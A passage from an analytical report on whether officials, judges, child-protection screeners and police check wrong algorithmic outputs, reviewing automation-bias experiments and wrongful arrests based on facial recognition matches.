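- the company compared defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin;
- such tools need regular monitoring and updating as populations change.

Stevenson and Doleac cite the case as an example of how little courts have restricted these tools.

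A judge who reads a warning like this learns that scores can be wrong, but not whether the one in front of her is. Suppose 30 of every 100 high scores are mistaken. If she gives them all half as much weight, she discounts the 70 sound scores along with the 30 mistaken ones. To do better, she needs evidence specific to the case, such as proof that the tool counted another man's conviction. Loomis could check facts of that kind because he had access to the answers about himself, but he could not check how much each answer had contributed to his score.

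If judges mostly ignore risk scores, the warning might make matters worse by giving them another reason to ignore a good score. It could still help a defence lawyer, who can point to it and ask whether anyone has tested the tool on local defendants.

The rule against a determinative score is hard to enforce. A judge who imposes a five-year sentence can honestly cite the seriousness of the crime, the defendant's record and public safety, even if she would have given him three years without seeing the score. Experiments that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review suggest that judges are prone to anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. An appeal court can check whether the stated reasons justify five years, but it can't easily discover what the sentence would have been without the score.

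### From predictions to accusations

Research on sentencing guidelines, an older and simpler form of advice, provides some evidence of what judges do when a recommendation is wrong. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. As Albright describes their results, these recommendations still influenced the sentence, whether they were too high or too low. People, not computers, made the errors, but the study is a closer test of automation bias than any average override rate. It suggests that judges who feel free to depart from a recommendation can still be influenced by an incorrect one.

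The bail and sentencing studies are also a poor guide to what officials do with an accusation. A judge can give a high risk score a little weight or a lot. An official who is unsure whether a claimant owes $3,000 has to accept or reject the whole allegation, and if the file contains only the flag, he has nothing to weigh it against. A bail judge also has the charge, the defendant's record and probably her own opinion of what makes people dangerous.

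Judges also have more freedom. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city could override a recommendation for any reason, while the benefit workers in Colorado often had no proper way to correct the computer. A judge might respond quite differently to several paragraphs of argument from a language model than to a risk score from 1 to 6. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that such a model could in theory base its predictions on unstructured material such as clinical reports, which would raise new questions about how to test it.

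Fear of blame may push judges to override lenient recommendations and benefit officials to accept automated debt flags. A judge who releases a defendant against her instincts may end up in the newspapers if he commits a violent crime, so she has a reason to reject a lenient recommendation even when it is sound. An official who confirms a false debt will rarely face consequences unless the claimant appeals and wins, but if he cancels a real debt, an auditor may ask why he ignored the flag.

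## Do officials follow outputs that are wrong?

Citron expects officials to follow a computer even when it is wrong, while the bail studies describe judges who often disregard its output. To test these views, researchers have to observe what people do when an output is wrong and they have access to evidence against it. Psychologists first did this with flight simulators. Others have since run experiments on citizens, civil servants and military cadets, and one team studied real officials who had unknowingly worked with faulty scores.

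### The flight simulator

In one of the founding experiments, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without an imperfect computer aid (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999). The participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a detailed account of what appears to be the same experiment.

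Each student sat at a screen with four parts. In one, the student had to follow a constantly moving target with a joystick. Another showed the aircraft passing coloured markers on a map, and the student had to press a button at each marker. A third showed four gauges, and the student had to respond whenever one moved into the red. For half the students, the fourth part showed messages from an automated aid, which announced these events and recommended what to press. The other half had to notice the events themselves.

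The eight short flights included 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right, so the students could catch any mistake by glancing at another part of the screen.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

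The abstract of the 1999 paper says that the students without the aid outperformed those with it. This is true of the events that the aid got wrong, but over all 100 events Skitka reports that the aided students did better:

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
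| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The figure of 6.0 comes from subtracting the other entries in its column from the total. The students gained about eleven correct responses from the aid and lost about six. An agency that looked only at the total would keep the aid, although checking the map or gauges would have prevented all the added errors.

Students with nothing at stake may have cared less about mistakes than an official would. But they could check the output against an instrument they knew to be infallible, which officials can seldom do. An official who compares a flag with a payslip, for example, has to consider that the payslip may be wrong.

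### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, helps explain such errors. Following an instruction is a mental shortcut, since it takes less effort than reading a gauge and working out what to do. The joystick also competed for the students' attention, and complacency tends to set in when people have to divide their attention between tasks. People may also share responsibility with a computer as they would with a colleague, and make less effort because the computer seems to be monitoring too.

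Skitka found some support for the last explanation. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation with following wrong instructions was strong (0.66). But she asked them after the task, so some may have been explaining errors that had other causes. In a second experiment, 144 students made similar errors, even when they worked in pairs.

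The students underestimated how reliable the aid was. It announced 94% of events, but their average guess was 81%. Yet they relied on it too much, so a person can know that a computer makes mistakes and still follow its wrong instructions. However, students who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions followed fewer of them.

Skitka distinguishes two ways someone might come to follow a wrong instruction from a computer. They may never look at the other evidence, or they may see it but give it too little weight because they trust the computer more. In a benefit office, one official might confirm a false debt without opening the payslip that disproves it, while another might read the payslip but assume the computer is right. Making the payslip easier to find would help only the first official.

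The 2010 review also finds that such errors are more likely when a system is usually right and its user is busy. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which similarly found that people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

Suppose one program is wrong in 100 of every 1,000 flags, and its reviewers, who are used to finding mistakes, approve 40% of the wrong flags, which leads to 40 false demands. A more accurate program is wrong in only 20 of every 1,000 flags, but its reviewers rarely find mistakes and approve 80% of the wrong flags, which leads to 16 false demands. The more accurate program harms fewer people, but a person it wrongly flags has only a 20% chance of the reviewer catching the mistake, compared with 60% under the less accurate program.

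### Three experiments in the Netherlands

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested whether the effect seen in cockpits also occurs in government. They asked Dutch participants to act as board members of a school that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. The scenario was inspired by Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithmic score despite her good record.

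For each teacher, participants saw a brief written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that human consultants had, and they told both groups that the scores were 95% accurate. The scores and evaluations always conflicted, because the teacher with the lowest score had a good or mixed evaluation and one of her colleagues had the bad one.

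Participants did not dismiss the low-scoring teacher more often when they thought that the score came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a human expert. The result did not support the idea that people defer more to computers than to human experts.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
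| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences among citizens were small enough to be due to chance. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the experts. When the researchers combined the two groups of citizens, the margin of error still allowed for a real effect of about four percentage points in favour of the algorithm, but not a much larger one.

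The paper's third study, like the researchers' earlier work, found no evidence of automation bias. The abstract describes the third study as "supporting our prior findings as to automation bias", which could be misread to mean that the researchers had found the bias.

Unlike the flight simulator study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments compared how participants responded to advice from an algorithm and to the same advice from people. Someone who deferred equally to both would show no automation bias by this test, even if the advice caused errors he would never have made alone. But the scores seem to have had little influence. In the first study, 11.5% of the algorithm group dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, and 11.2% dismissed the teacher whom neither source had rated worst.

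It isn't clear that following the score would have been a mistake. A participant who believed it was 95% accurate had a good reason to prefer it to one personnel officer's opinion. The large majority who went by the written evaluation may have been sensibly sceptical of the score, or averse to numerical advice. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the task had no correct answer.

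### A Moroccan surname

The second and third studies also tested selective adherence by giving the low-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one, El Amrani. Among 792 citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the low score when the teacher was named El Amrani and 8.6% when the teacher had a Dutch name.

The evidence for this difference is weak. The difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a test for an effect in one direction, which the researchers had specified in advance. Most of it came from participants who thought human experts had produced the score. They followed the score 12.9% of the time against El Amrani and 6.2% against the Dutch teacher, compared with 11.6% and 10.6% for participants who thought an algorithm had produced it. Chance could explain why the gap was smaller for the algorithm, so the result doesn't show that automated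 advice is free from selective adherence. But it offers little direct support for the idea that people follow computers more readily against minorities.

The civil servants did the opposite. They followed the low score less often when it concerned El Amrani (5.0% of cases) than when it concerned a Dutch teacher (8.3%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the main reason was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had brought down the government a few weeks earlier. The tax authorities had wrongly accused many families of foreign descent of fraud. About a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of a public body using algorithms.

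One comparison supports this explanation for their distrust of the algorithm. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the experts, a difference that could be due to chance. But the survey panel also had links to the government, and some participants may have given the answer they thought a civil servant should give. Under either explanation, we don't know how they would behave outside a survey once the scandal had faded.

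### Laypeople and risk scores

American experiments have found that people follow risk scores selectively. Green and Chen gave laypeople details of arrests and asked them to predict whether the defendants would reoffend. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's summary of two of Green and Chen's 2019 papers, participants followed the algorithm more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. Green and Chen's work made Green doubt that people can tell good advice from bad.

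In another 2019 study, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi gave laypeople a similar task and found that the algorithm's predictions did not significantly change their decisions, even when participants learned how accurate the predictions had been or had an incentive to be right. Like the bail research, this suggests that people may give a prediction less weight than it deserves.

But neither team gave participants separate evidence that contradicted the advice, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider these experiments poorly suited to testing automation bias. A person who accepted a mistaken risk score may have had no way to know it was wrong.

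### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues come closer to a strict measure of automation bias, because they recorded what people thought before they saw the advice. Participants looked at an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, which might be wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

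The researchers compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of trials, and the other group did so in 9.0%.

Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong AI advice and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. Even these rates seem to understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because they appear to include people whose first answer was already wrong and who had no correct answer to abandon.

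Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. This comparison is doubtful because they counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer, and their number of trials suggests that they included cases in which the AI agreed with the first answer. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after learning that the AI agreed would then count as averse to algorithms.

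The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing, but their training may not be the reason. They were better at the task, answering 77% of the practice rounds correctly, while the public answered 52% correctly, little better than guessing. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But the cadets also differed from the public in nationality and interests, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did.

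The cadets did respond sensibly to information about the quality of the advice. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively as when told that the testing was unfinished. This information made almost no difference to how often members of the public changed their answers. Neither group followed the AI significantly more than the human analyst, which agrees with the Dutch results for citizens.

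### Child protection screeners

The people in these experiments knew that nobody would suffer from their mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines real decisions at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether a social worker should investigate. Green acknowledges that the hotline's staff caught some errors.

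In August 2016 the county began showing screeners a risk score from 1 to 20, which a program calculated from the county's records on the family. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home was 18 or above, the screen labelled the investigation "mandatory". The screener could still decide against investigating, but needed a supervisor's approval.

The county later found that some database queries had returned zero instead of details of a family's history, so the program had calculated some scores from wrong information. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared the screeners' decisions with both the original and corrected versions. Setting up such a test deliberately would have been unethical because it would have meant giving officials false information about children at risk.

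The study covers 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017. The tool influenced the screeners. They sent about 45% of calls for investigation both before and after its introduction, but afterwards they chose more high-risk cases and fewer low-risk ones. Among calls whose recalculated score qualified them for the mandatory label, the share sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71%.

When the fault made a score too low, screeners often recognised the danger anyway. They sent almost 60% of calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15 for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. They referred calls that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

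These seem to have been good decisions. In the same range of scores, the county provided services to the family in more than half of the underestimated cases that screeners sent for investigation, compared with 15% of the other cases.

The screeners were less successful with false alarms. They investigated 57% of the calls that had a mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66% of all calls with that label. They were more likely to reject a label when it was wrong, even though rejecting one required a supervisor's approval, but they still followed most wrong labels. At lower scores, the researchers found no clear sign that screeners corrected overestimates.

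The 57% is not a rate of automation bias, because nobody knows what the screeners would have done without the label. If they would have investigated 45 of every 100 mislabelled calls, the same share as for calls in general, the label added 12 investigations, but it added none if they would have investigated 57 anyway. A mislabelled family may still have needed investigating, because a "wrong" score here means only that the program should have produced a different number.

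The test was fairly mild because most displayed scores were correct or nearly so. Some differences arose because the county's information changed after the call, for example when investigators identified a different adult as the suspected abuser. The researchers found no sign of selective adherence. Screeners became more likely to investigate the highest-risk calls for both Black and white children, slightly more so for white children, and their response did not seem to depend on how poor the neighbourhood was.

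This is the best evidence that officials can resist wrong outputs while still using sound ones, and it is hard to reconcile with Citron's view that a reviewer makes little difference. But the screeners were weaker at catching false alarms, which are the errors that matter to someone facing a false debt or a mistaken arrest. A fraud office whose staff behaved the same way would be better at finding frauds its program had missed than at clearing innocent people it had flagged.

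Other officials may show the opposite tendency. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges in Bushway, Owens and Piehl's study of miscalculated sentences tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the studies' designs. They put the contrary evidence in different places and compared people's decisions with different things.

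| Study | Where the contrary evidence was | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator | Elsewhere on a busy screen | People with and without the aid |
| Dutch school board | In a table beside the score | The same score from an algorithm and from experts |
| West Point | In the picture, before the advice arrived | Each person's answers before and after the advice |
| Allegheny County | In the call and the family's records | Decisions on wrong and correct scores |

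Participants in the Dutch experiments could hardly miss the contrary evidence and had no joystick to operate at the same time, so they had little chance to become complacent. Students in the flight simulator had to divide their attention and could more easily miss the contrary evidence, and they made many more errors. Officials who handle 200 flags a day and need several clicks to reach a payroll record work in conditions closer to the simulator, while those who see the flag and the payslip side by side are closer to the Dutch participants.

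Deference may also depend on the kind of question. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, meaning questions with a true answer that a person could in principle find, such as whether a gauge is in the red. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts of what people will do, which are bound to be wrong some of the time. If this pattern holds in government, officials will be more likely to defer to an alleged debt or a face match than to a prediction that someone will reoffend. Citron's account of benefit offices and the bail research could then both be largely right.

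The screeners may have succeeded partly because they had learned to judge calls before the tool existed and could still see the records it used to calculate its scores. The researchers don't know whether staff who started after the tool arrived would do as well. Citron predicted that officials who work with computers for years will forget the rules, but a study of the tool's first seventeen months can't test that.

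High stakes could make an official more careful, and earlier research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found less automation bias among people who had to account for their decisions. But officials don't always have to account for both kinds of error. A screener can expect an inquiry if they dismiss a report and the child then comes to harm, but a needless visit to a family will probably attract less attention. That may be one reason the screeners were better at catching scores that were too low.

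A scandal can also change behaviour for a while, and the Dutch civil servants had just watched a government resign over false accusations. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could increase as officials gain experience with systems that usually work, so a result from early 2021 may not hold for the same offices today.

### A study that could settle the question

None of these studies observed the people who confirm alleged debts or fraud flags. A direct test would give benefit officials closed case files for which the researchers already knew the correct answer. Some officials would see a file with a computer's flag, others would see the same file without it, and others would see the same allegation from a colleague. The main measure would be how many more innocent people's files officials wrongly act on with the flag than without it. Comparing the computer's flag with the colleague's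 allegation would show whether any effect is specific to computers. The test would also need to include genuine debts, to measure how many more of them officials find with the flags.

The researchers could also vary the conditions on which the existing studies disagree. Some files would contain the payslip that disproves the debt, while in others the official would have to call the employer to learn about it. Some officials would have 20 files a day and others 200. The researchers could also change the claimant's name to test for selective adherence.

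Such a study would have to be large. Suppose officials wrongly act on 20% of innocent files without a flag and 30% with one. Researchers would need about 290 innocent files in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If only 2% of flags are wrong, which might be realistic, officials would have to review about 14,500 flagged files to reach 290 innocent ones. That would take 50 officials a day and a half if each handled 200 files a day, but nearly three weeks at 20 a day. The study would actually need more files than this, because several decisions by one official provide less information than the same number of decisions by different people.

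Officials who know they are being tested may also check more carefully than usual. To avoid this, the agency could mix the closed files into their ordinary work and stop any resulting letters before they went out, so that no claimant received a false demand. It would have to tell officials in general terms that such tests take place, and perhaps promise not to discipline them over the results.

An agency that discovers a fault in its own software has an easier way to study this question. It could recalculate the affected outputs and compare how officials responded to the wrong outputs and to the correct ones, as Allegheny County allowed researchers to do. To do this, the agency must have kept a record of what each official saw on the screen, and it must be willing to let outsiders study its mistake.

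## Do police check facial recognition matches?

The child-protection screeners in Allegheny County could check a wrong score against the call they had just taken and the family's records, but a detective who receives a face match may have only a name and two similar photographs. Unless he looks for other evidence, he has nothing to check the match against, and he may first hear of a mistake from the person he arrests.

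### From an image to a name

Police use facial recognition in two main ways. A live system scans passers-by and alerts officers when a face resembles someone on a watchlist, so police already know whom they are looking for. A retrospective search starts with an image of an unknown person and suggests who that person might be.

*Police use of facial recognition*, a British government guide, describes how a retrospective search works in England and Wales. An investigator sends an image from a security camera, phone or doorbell to a trained operator. The operator uses software to compare it with the custody photographs in the Police National Database, and the software returns a list of possible matches. The database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The operator checks the most similar faces and passes any likely match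 to the investigator, who should then find out whether that person was connected to the crime.

A facial recognition score measures how similar two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. If the culprit has never been in custody, the top candidate will be an innocent person who looks like him, and a larger database contains more such people. Suppose a stranger's photograph has a one in a million chance of scoring 85% or more against a blurry image. A search of 16.5 million strangers would then produce about 16 innocent people with such scores. If the culprit is in the database too, and the police know nothing else about the candidates, each has about a 6% chance of being the culprit.

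A police force can raise the minimum score, or threshold, for the software to list a candidate, but this will exclude some real culprits along with the lookalikes. British police faced this choice in 2024, when tests showed that the national database's algorithm returned more false matches for some demographic groups. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, police chiefs announced a higher threshold that November and lowered it again the same month after feedback from officers. With a lower threshold, the people who check the results have more false matches to rule out.

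Police can arrest the wrong person even when the facial recognition match is correct. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes a sex offender in Jacksonville, Florida, who used two photographs from another man's Facebook page on a dating app, where he tried to meet someone he thought was a 13-year-old girl. The sheriff's office searched for the face and arrested the man in the photographs. The software had matched the face correctly, so a reviewer who compared the images again would have confirmed the match. Police needed evidence of who controlled the account to discover the mistake.

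### How a line-up can repeat the computer's choice

Detectives often test a match by putting the candidate's photograph in a line-up and asking a witness to choose. If the witness picks the candidate, that choice may not be independent evidence, because the software chose him for looking like the culprit and the witness may have picked him for the same reason. The American Civil Liberties Union, which has represented several people whom police wrongly arrested after such searches, calls this a "rigged lineup" in a 2024 summary of its settlement with Detroit.

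The other photographs in the line-up can make this worse, because police normally choose them to resemble the suspect. A suspect found by facial recognition may therefore be the only person in the line-up chosen for resembling the culprit, as the ACLU argued in a lawsuit quoted in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*.

The effect on the value of the evidence can be large. Suppose detectives think there is a 30% chance that their suspect robbed a shop, and that a witness who sees the real robber's photograph picks it 60% of the time. If the suspect is innocent and an anonymous caller gave his name, the witness might pick him 5% of the time. If a computer found him because he looks like the robber, she might pick him 40% of the time. Once she has picked him, the chance that he is guilty is

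*p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is the chance that he was guilty before the line-up, *h* the chance that she picks a guilty suspect and *f* the chance that she picks an innocent one. With these figures, the line-up raises the chance of guilt from 30% to 84% for the man named by the caller, but only to 39% for the man found by the computer. The witness may sound equally certain in both cases.

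A detective who compares the suspect's driving-licence photograph with the footage is largely repeating the computer's test, though he may sincerely believe he has checked the match himself.

### Three arrests

In 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. A facial recognition search of the security footage led police to Robert Williams, and a security contractor who had seen only the video picked him out of a photo line-up. Police arrested him at his home in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the image from the shop, he held it beside his face to show he was not the man in it. He later found a video he had posted on Instagram while driving home from work at about the time of the theft.

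The Detroit police told Michigan Public, in *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), that officers had been following general policies on technology, identification and arrests. They adopted a specific policy on facial recognition afterwards. The ACLU says on its case page, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, that the city had not trained officers in the dangers of misusing the technology. Detroit paid Williams $300,000, as ABC News reported in *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, but did not admit liability.

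Angela Lipps spent far longer in jail. In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake military identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo used Clearview AI, which has a database of billions of photographs from the internet, and it suggested Lipps, a grandmother living more than 1,000 miles away in Tennessee, as a match. West Fargo police shared the result with Fargo police but charged nobody in their own case because they lacked evidence, according to *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes* (Sottile, 2026).

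A Fargo detective compared the footage with photographs from Lipps's driving licence and social media, and decided from her face, build and hair that she was the culprit. A judge signed a warrant on 1 July. US marshals arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July, and nobody from the Fargo department had contacted her before then, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail and another 50 in North Dakota before Fargo police met her and her lawyer on 19 December. Her bank records showed her buying cigarettes and depositing Social Security cheques in Tennessee at the time of the frauds, and the case ended on Christmas Eve.

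Fargo's then police chief, Dave Zibolski, acknowledged "a few errors". He told CNN that investigators had also taken steps "independent of AI", and said that his senior officers had not known about West Fargo's system and would have forbidden its use. Lipps's lawyer, Jay Greenwood, told Fox News that detectives did no investigating before the arrest beyond looking at her social media pages (*Facial recognition jails innocent grandmother, attorney says*).

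The two sides also disagree about why she was in jail for so long. Zibolski's successor told Fox News that Tennessee had held her on a probation violation and did not tell North Dakota until 20 October that she had waived extradition. Her lawyers say they have seen an email telling North Dakota officers about her arrest on the day it happened. In September 2026 Lipps sued the city and the detective in federal court (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). She is seeking $10 million (ABC News, 2026, *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match*).

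The third case began in April 2025, when a man in Jacksonville bought a stolen car from someone he met in a grocery store car park. Investigators ran surveillance footage through facial recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed he was at work when the thief sold the car. He spent 33 days in custody in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

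The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office told a local television station that it was wrong to assume facial recognition had been the deciding factor. But the only other investigative step Reason could identify was that detectives showed a photo line-up to the witness and his brother. A year earlier, the sheriff had said about another arrest that he would throw any detective out of his office for offering a face match as sufficient grounds.

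| Suspect | Evidence against the match | Who could have checked it | When the error came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | His appearance and an Instagram video | Detroit detectives, by speaking to him before seeking a warrant | After his arrest, when detectives showed him the image |
| Angela Lipps | Bank records from Tennessee | The Fargo detective, or a prosecutor who asked for proof that she had travelled | 158 days after her arrest, when her lawyer produced the records |
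| Jalil Richardson | Time cards and a home 400 miles away | Jacksonville detectives, by calling his employer | During his 86 days in custody |

In two of these cases, detectives could have answered the main question by checking an employer's or a bank's records, without contacting the suspect. Detectives sometimes have good reason to avoid that contact, because a suspect might flee or destroy evidence.

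It's easier to show that a face match caused an error than that a fraud flag did, because without the match the police would have had no reason to suspect people who lived hundreds of miles away. It's harder to know what persuaded the detectives. The detective in Fargo may have trusted the software, or may have distrusted it but found the photographs convincing.

### What the known cases can show

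By mid-2026 the ACLU had identified at least 15 people in the United States whom police had arrested since 2019 because of a wrong face match. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this count without knowing how many searches American police make and how many arrests follow. The count is probably too low, because a wrongly arrested person has to learn that police used facial recognition, clear their name and attract the attention of a lawyer or reporter. Some may plead guilty first. An ACLU lawyer told Fortune (2024) that defendants often face heavy pressure to do so after a match and a line-up.

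According to Tom's Hardware, a *Washington Post* investigation of eight wrongful arrests found that in every case officers had skipped basic steps, such as checking alibis or comparing physical descriptions. But when a detective checks an alibi and rules the person out, there is no wrongful arrest to investigate, so the eight cases cannot show how often officers check a match properly.

Clearview makes police acknowledge that its results are "indicative and not definitive". The ACLU of Maryland wrote in a letter to the state's police that in most known wrongful arrests, officers had received a warning of this kind and made the arrest anyway. These cases show that warnings don't stop every wrongful arrest, but they leave out any that a warning prevented.

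Police staff seem to reject many of the possible matches that facial recognition software lists. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner (2025) reported that Police Scotland searched the national database with 3,813 images in 2023–24, and that about 2% of searches gave a positive match or a lead. If the software listed possible matches for most of those images, the operators must have rejected nearly all of them. The figure doesn't show whether they kept the right ones, or what detectives did with the names they received.

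### What British inspectors found

The best recent evidence about routine searches comes from HM Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects the police in England and Wales. Its inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026 and published their report in November. British law enforcement runs more than 300,000 retrospective searches a year, so even a low rate of careless checking could affect many people.

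Some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a potential match through further enquiries, according to the inspectors' press notice, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators did not know that a result was intelligence (a lead to follow up), not evidence. Experienced investigators generally knew this, but less experienced ones were more likely to request searches. The inspectors still consider the technology a valuable investigative tool.

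Inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology and took inappropriate action. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance, called the findings alarming and pointed to Alvi Choudhury, whom police wrongly arrested and held for nine hours. "A small number" is hard to interpret without knowing how many cases the inspectors examined. The inspectors also couldn't tell whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

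Police forces' own audits ought to answer some of these questions. National rules require each force to examine 1% of its search records. LBC reports the following results from the National Police Chiefs' Council:

| What forces had done | Number of forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
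| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

The categories add up to 43, the number of local forces in England and Wales, so it seems that only 12 could show they had done enough auditing. The other 31 may have used the technology well, but neither their chiefs nor the public can be sure. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the UK's data protection regulator had audited five forces earlier in the year and found that retrospective searches complied less well with its requirements than live ones.

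Alongside the inspection report, the Home Office published a survey of 779 people who use the national database. A face match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two-thirds could not remember receiving any training on facial recognition in the past year.

Only 13% of eligible users took part (779 of about 6,000), and they may have been more interested in the subject, or more worried about it, than their colleagues. Even if everyone who did not reply knew the status of the database's results, about 260 people with access to it did not, and the true number could be many times higher. The survey also covered database users, while many of the investigators who receive a match never search the database themselves. An officer can also know the rule and still skip the check when she is busy.

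Amanda Blakeman, who leads the police chiefs' work on the database, replied that searches provide leads and that investigators must make further checks before acting. She said police chiefs were already improving training and oversight. The inspectors made 16 recommendations, including a statutory code of practice and a policy in every force by mid-2027. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, promises a law and an independent body with the power to enforce standards, but leaves the details for later.

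### Eight wrong alerts

Police forces often report the accuracy of live facial recognition in a way that gives little indication of whether a particular alert is correct. Western Australia's police scanned more than 905,000 faces during a trial in 2026, according to *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review that quotes the force's figures. The system produced 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. The police gave the rate of incorrect alerts as 0.0009%, which is eight divided by the number of faces scanned, not the number of alerts.

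A passer-by can use this figure to judge how likely the cameras are to flag her by mistake, but an officer who has just received an alert needs to know how often alerts are wrong. Eight of the 209 alerts (3.8%, or about one in 26) pointed to the wrong person, so an officer could easily handle twenty correct alerts in a row and stop looking closely before the first wrong one.

The error rate per alert also depends on how many wanted people walk past. Suppose the same system scanned another 905,000 faces and again produced eight wrong alerts, but only 16 people on the watchlist walked past and it recognised all of them. The error rate per face would still be 0.0009%, but a third of the alerts (eight of 24) would be wrong.

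London's figures look better by either measure. POST reports that 2,067 of 2,077 live alerts by the Metropolitan Police were correct, so wrong alerts made up 0.5% of all alerts and 0.0003% of faces scanned. Neither force's figures apply to retrospective searches, where the images are often worse and the culprit may not be in the database. A wrong live alert is also easier to correct, because the officer can ask the person in front of her for identification, whereas Richardson was in another state when the software suggested him.

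### Rules against arresting on a match alone

Under Western Australia's policy, a live alert alone gives officers no grounds for arrest. Many American agencies have a similar rule for retrospective searches. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, which runs the face database used by police across Florida, says that results are never "matches" and that an independent investigation is required. It attributes wrongful arrests to "a people problem". Such a rule is easy to satisfy on paper, since a detective who adds a line-up can say she did not rely on the match alone.

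Under Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams, police may not hold a line-up based on a face match unless independent and reliable evidence already links the suspect to the crime. They also may not apply for an arrest warrant based on a match and a line-up alone. Detectives must document the independent evidence and have a supervisor review it. The city agreed to enforce these rules through a police directive attached to the federal court's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024).

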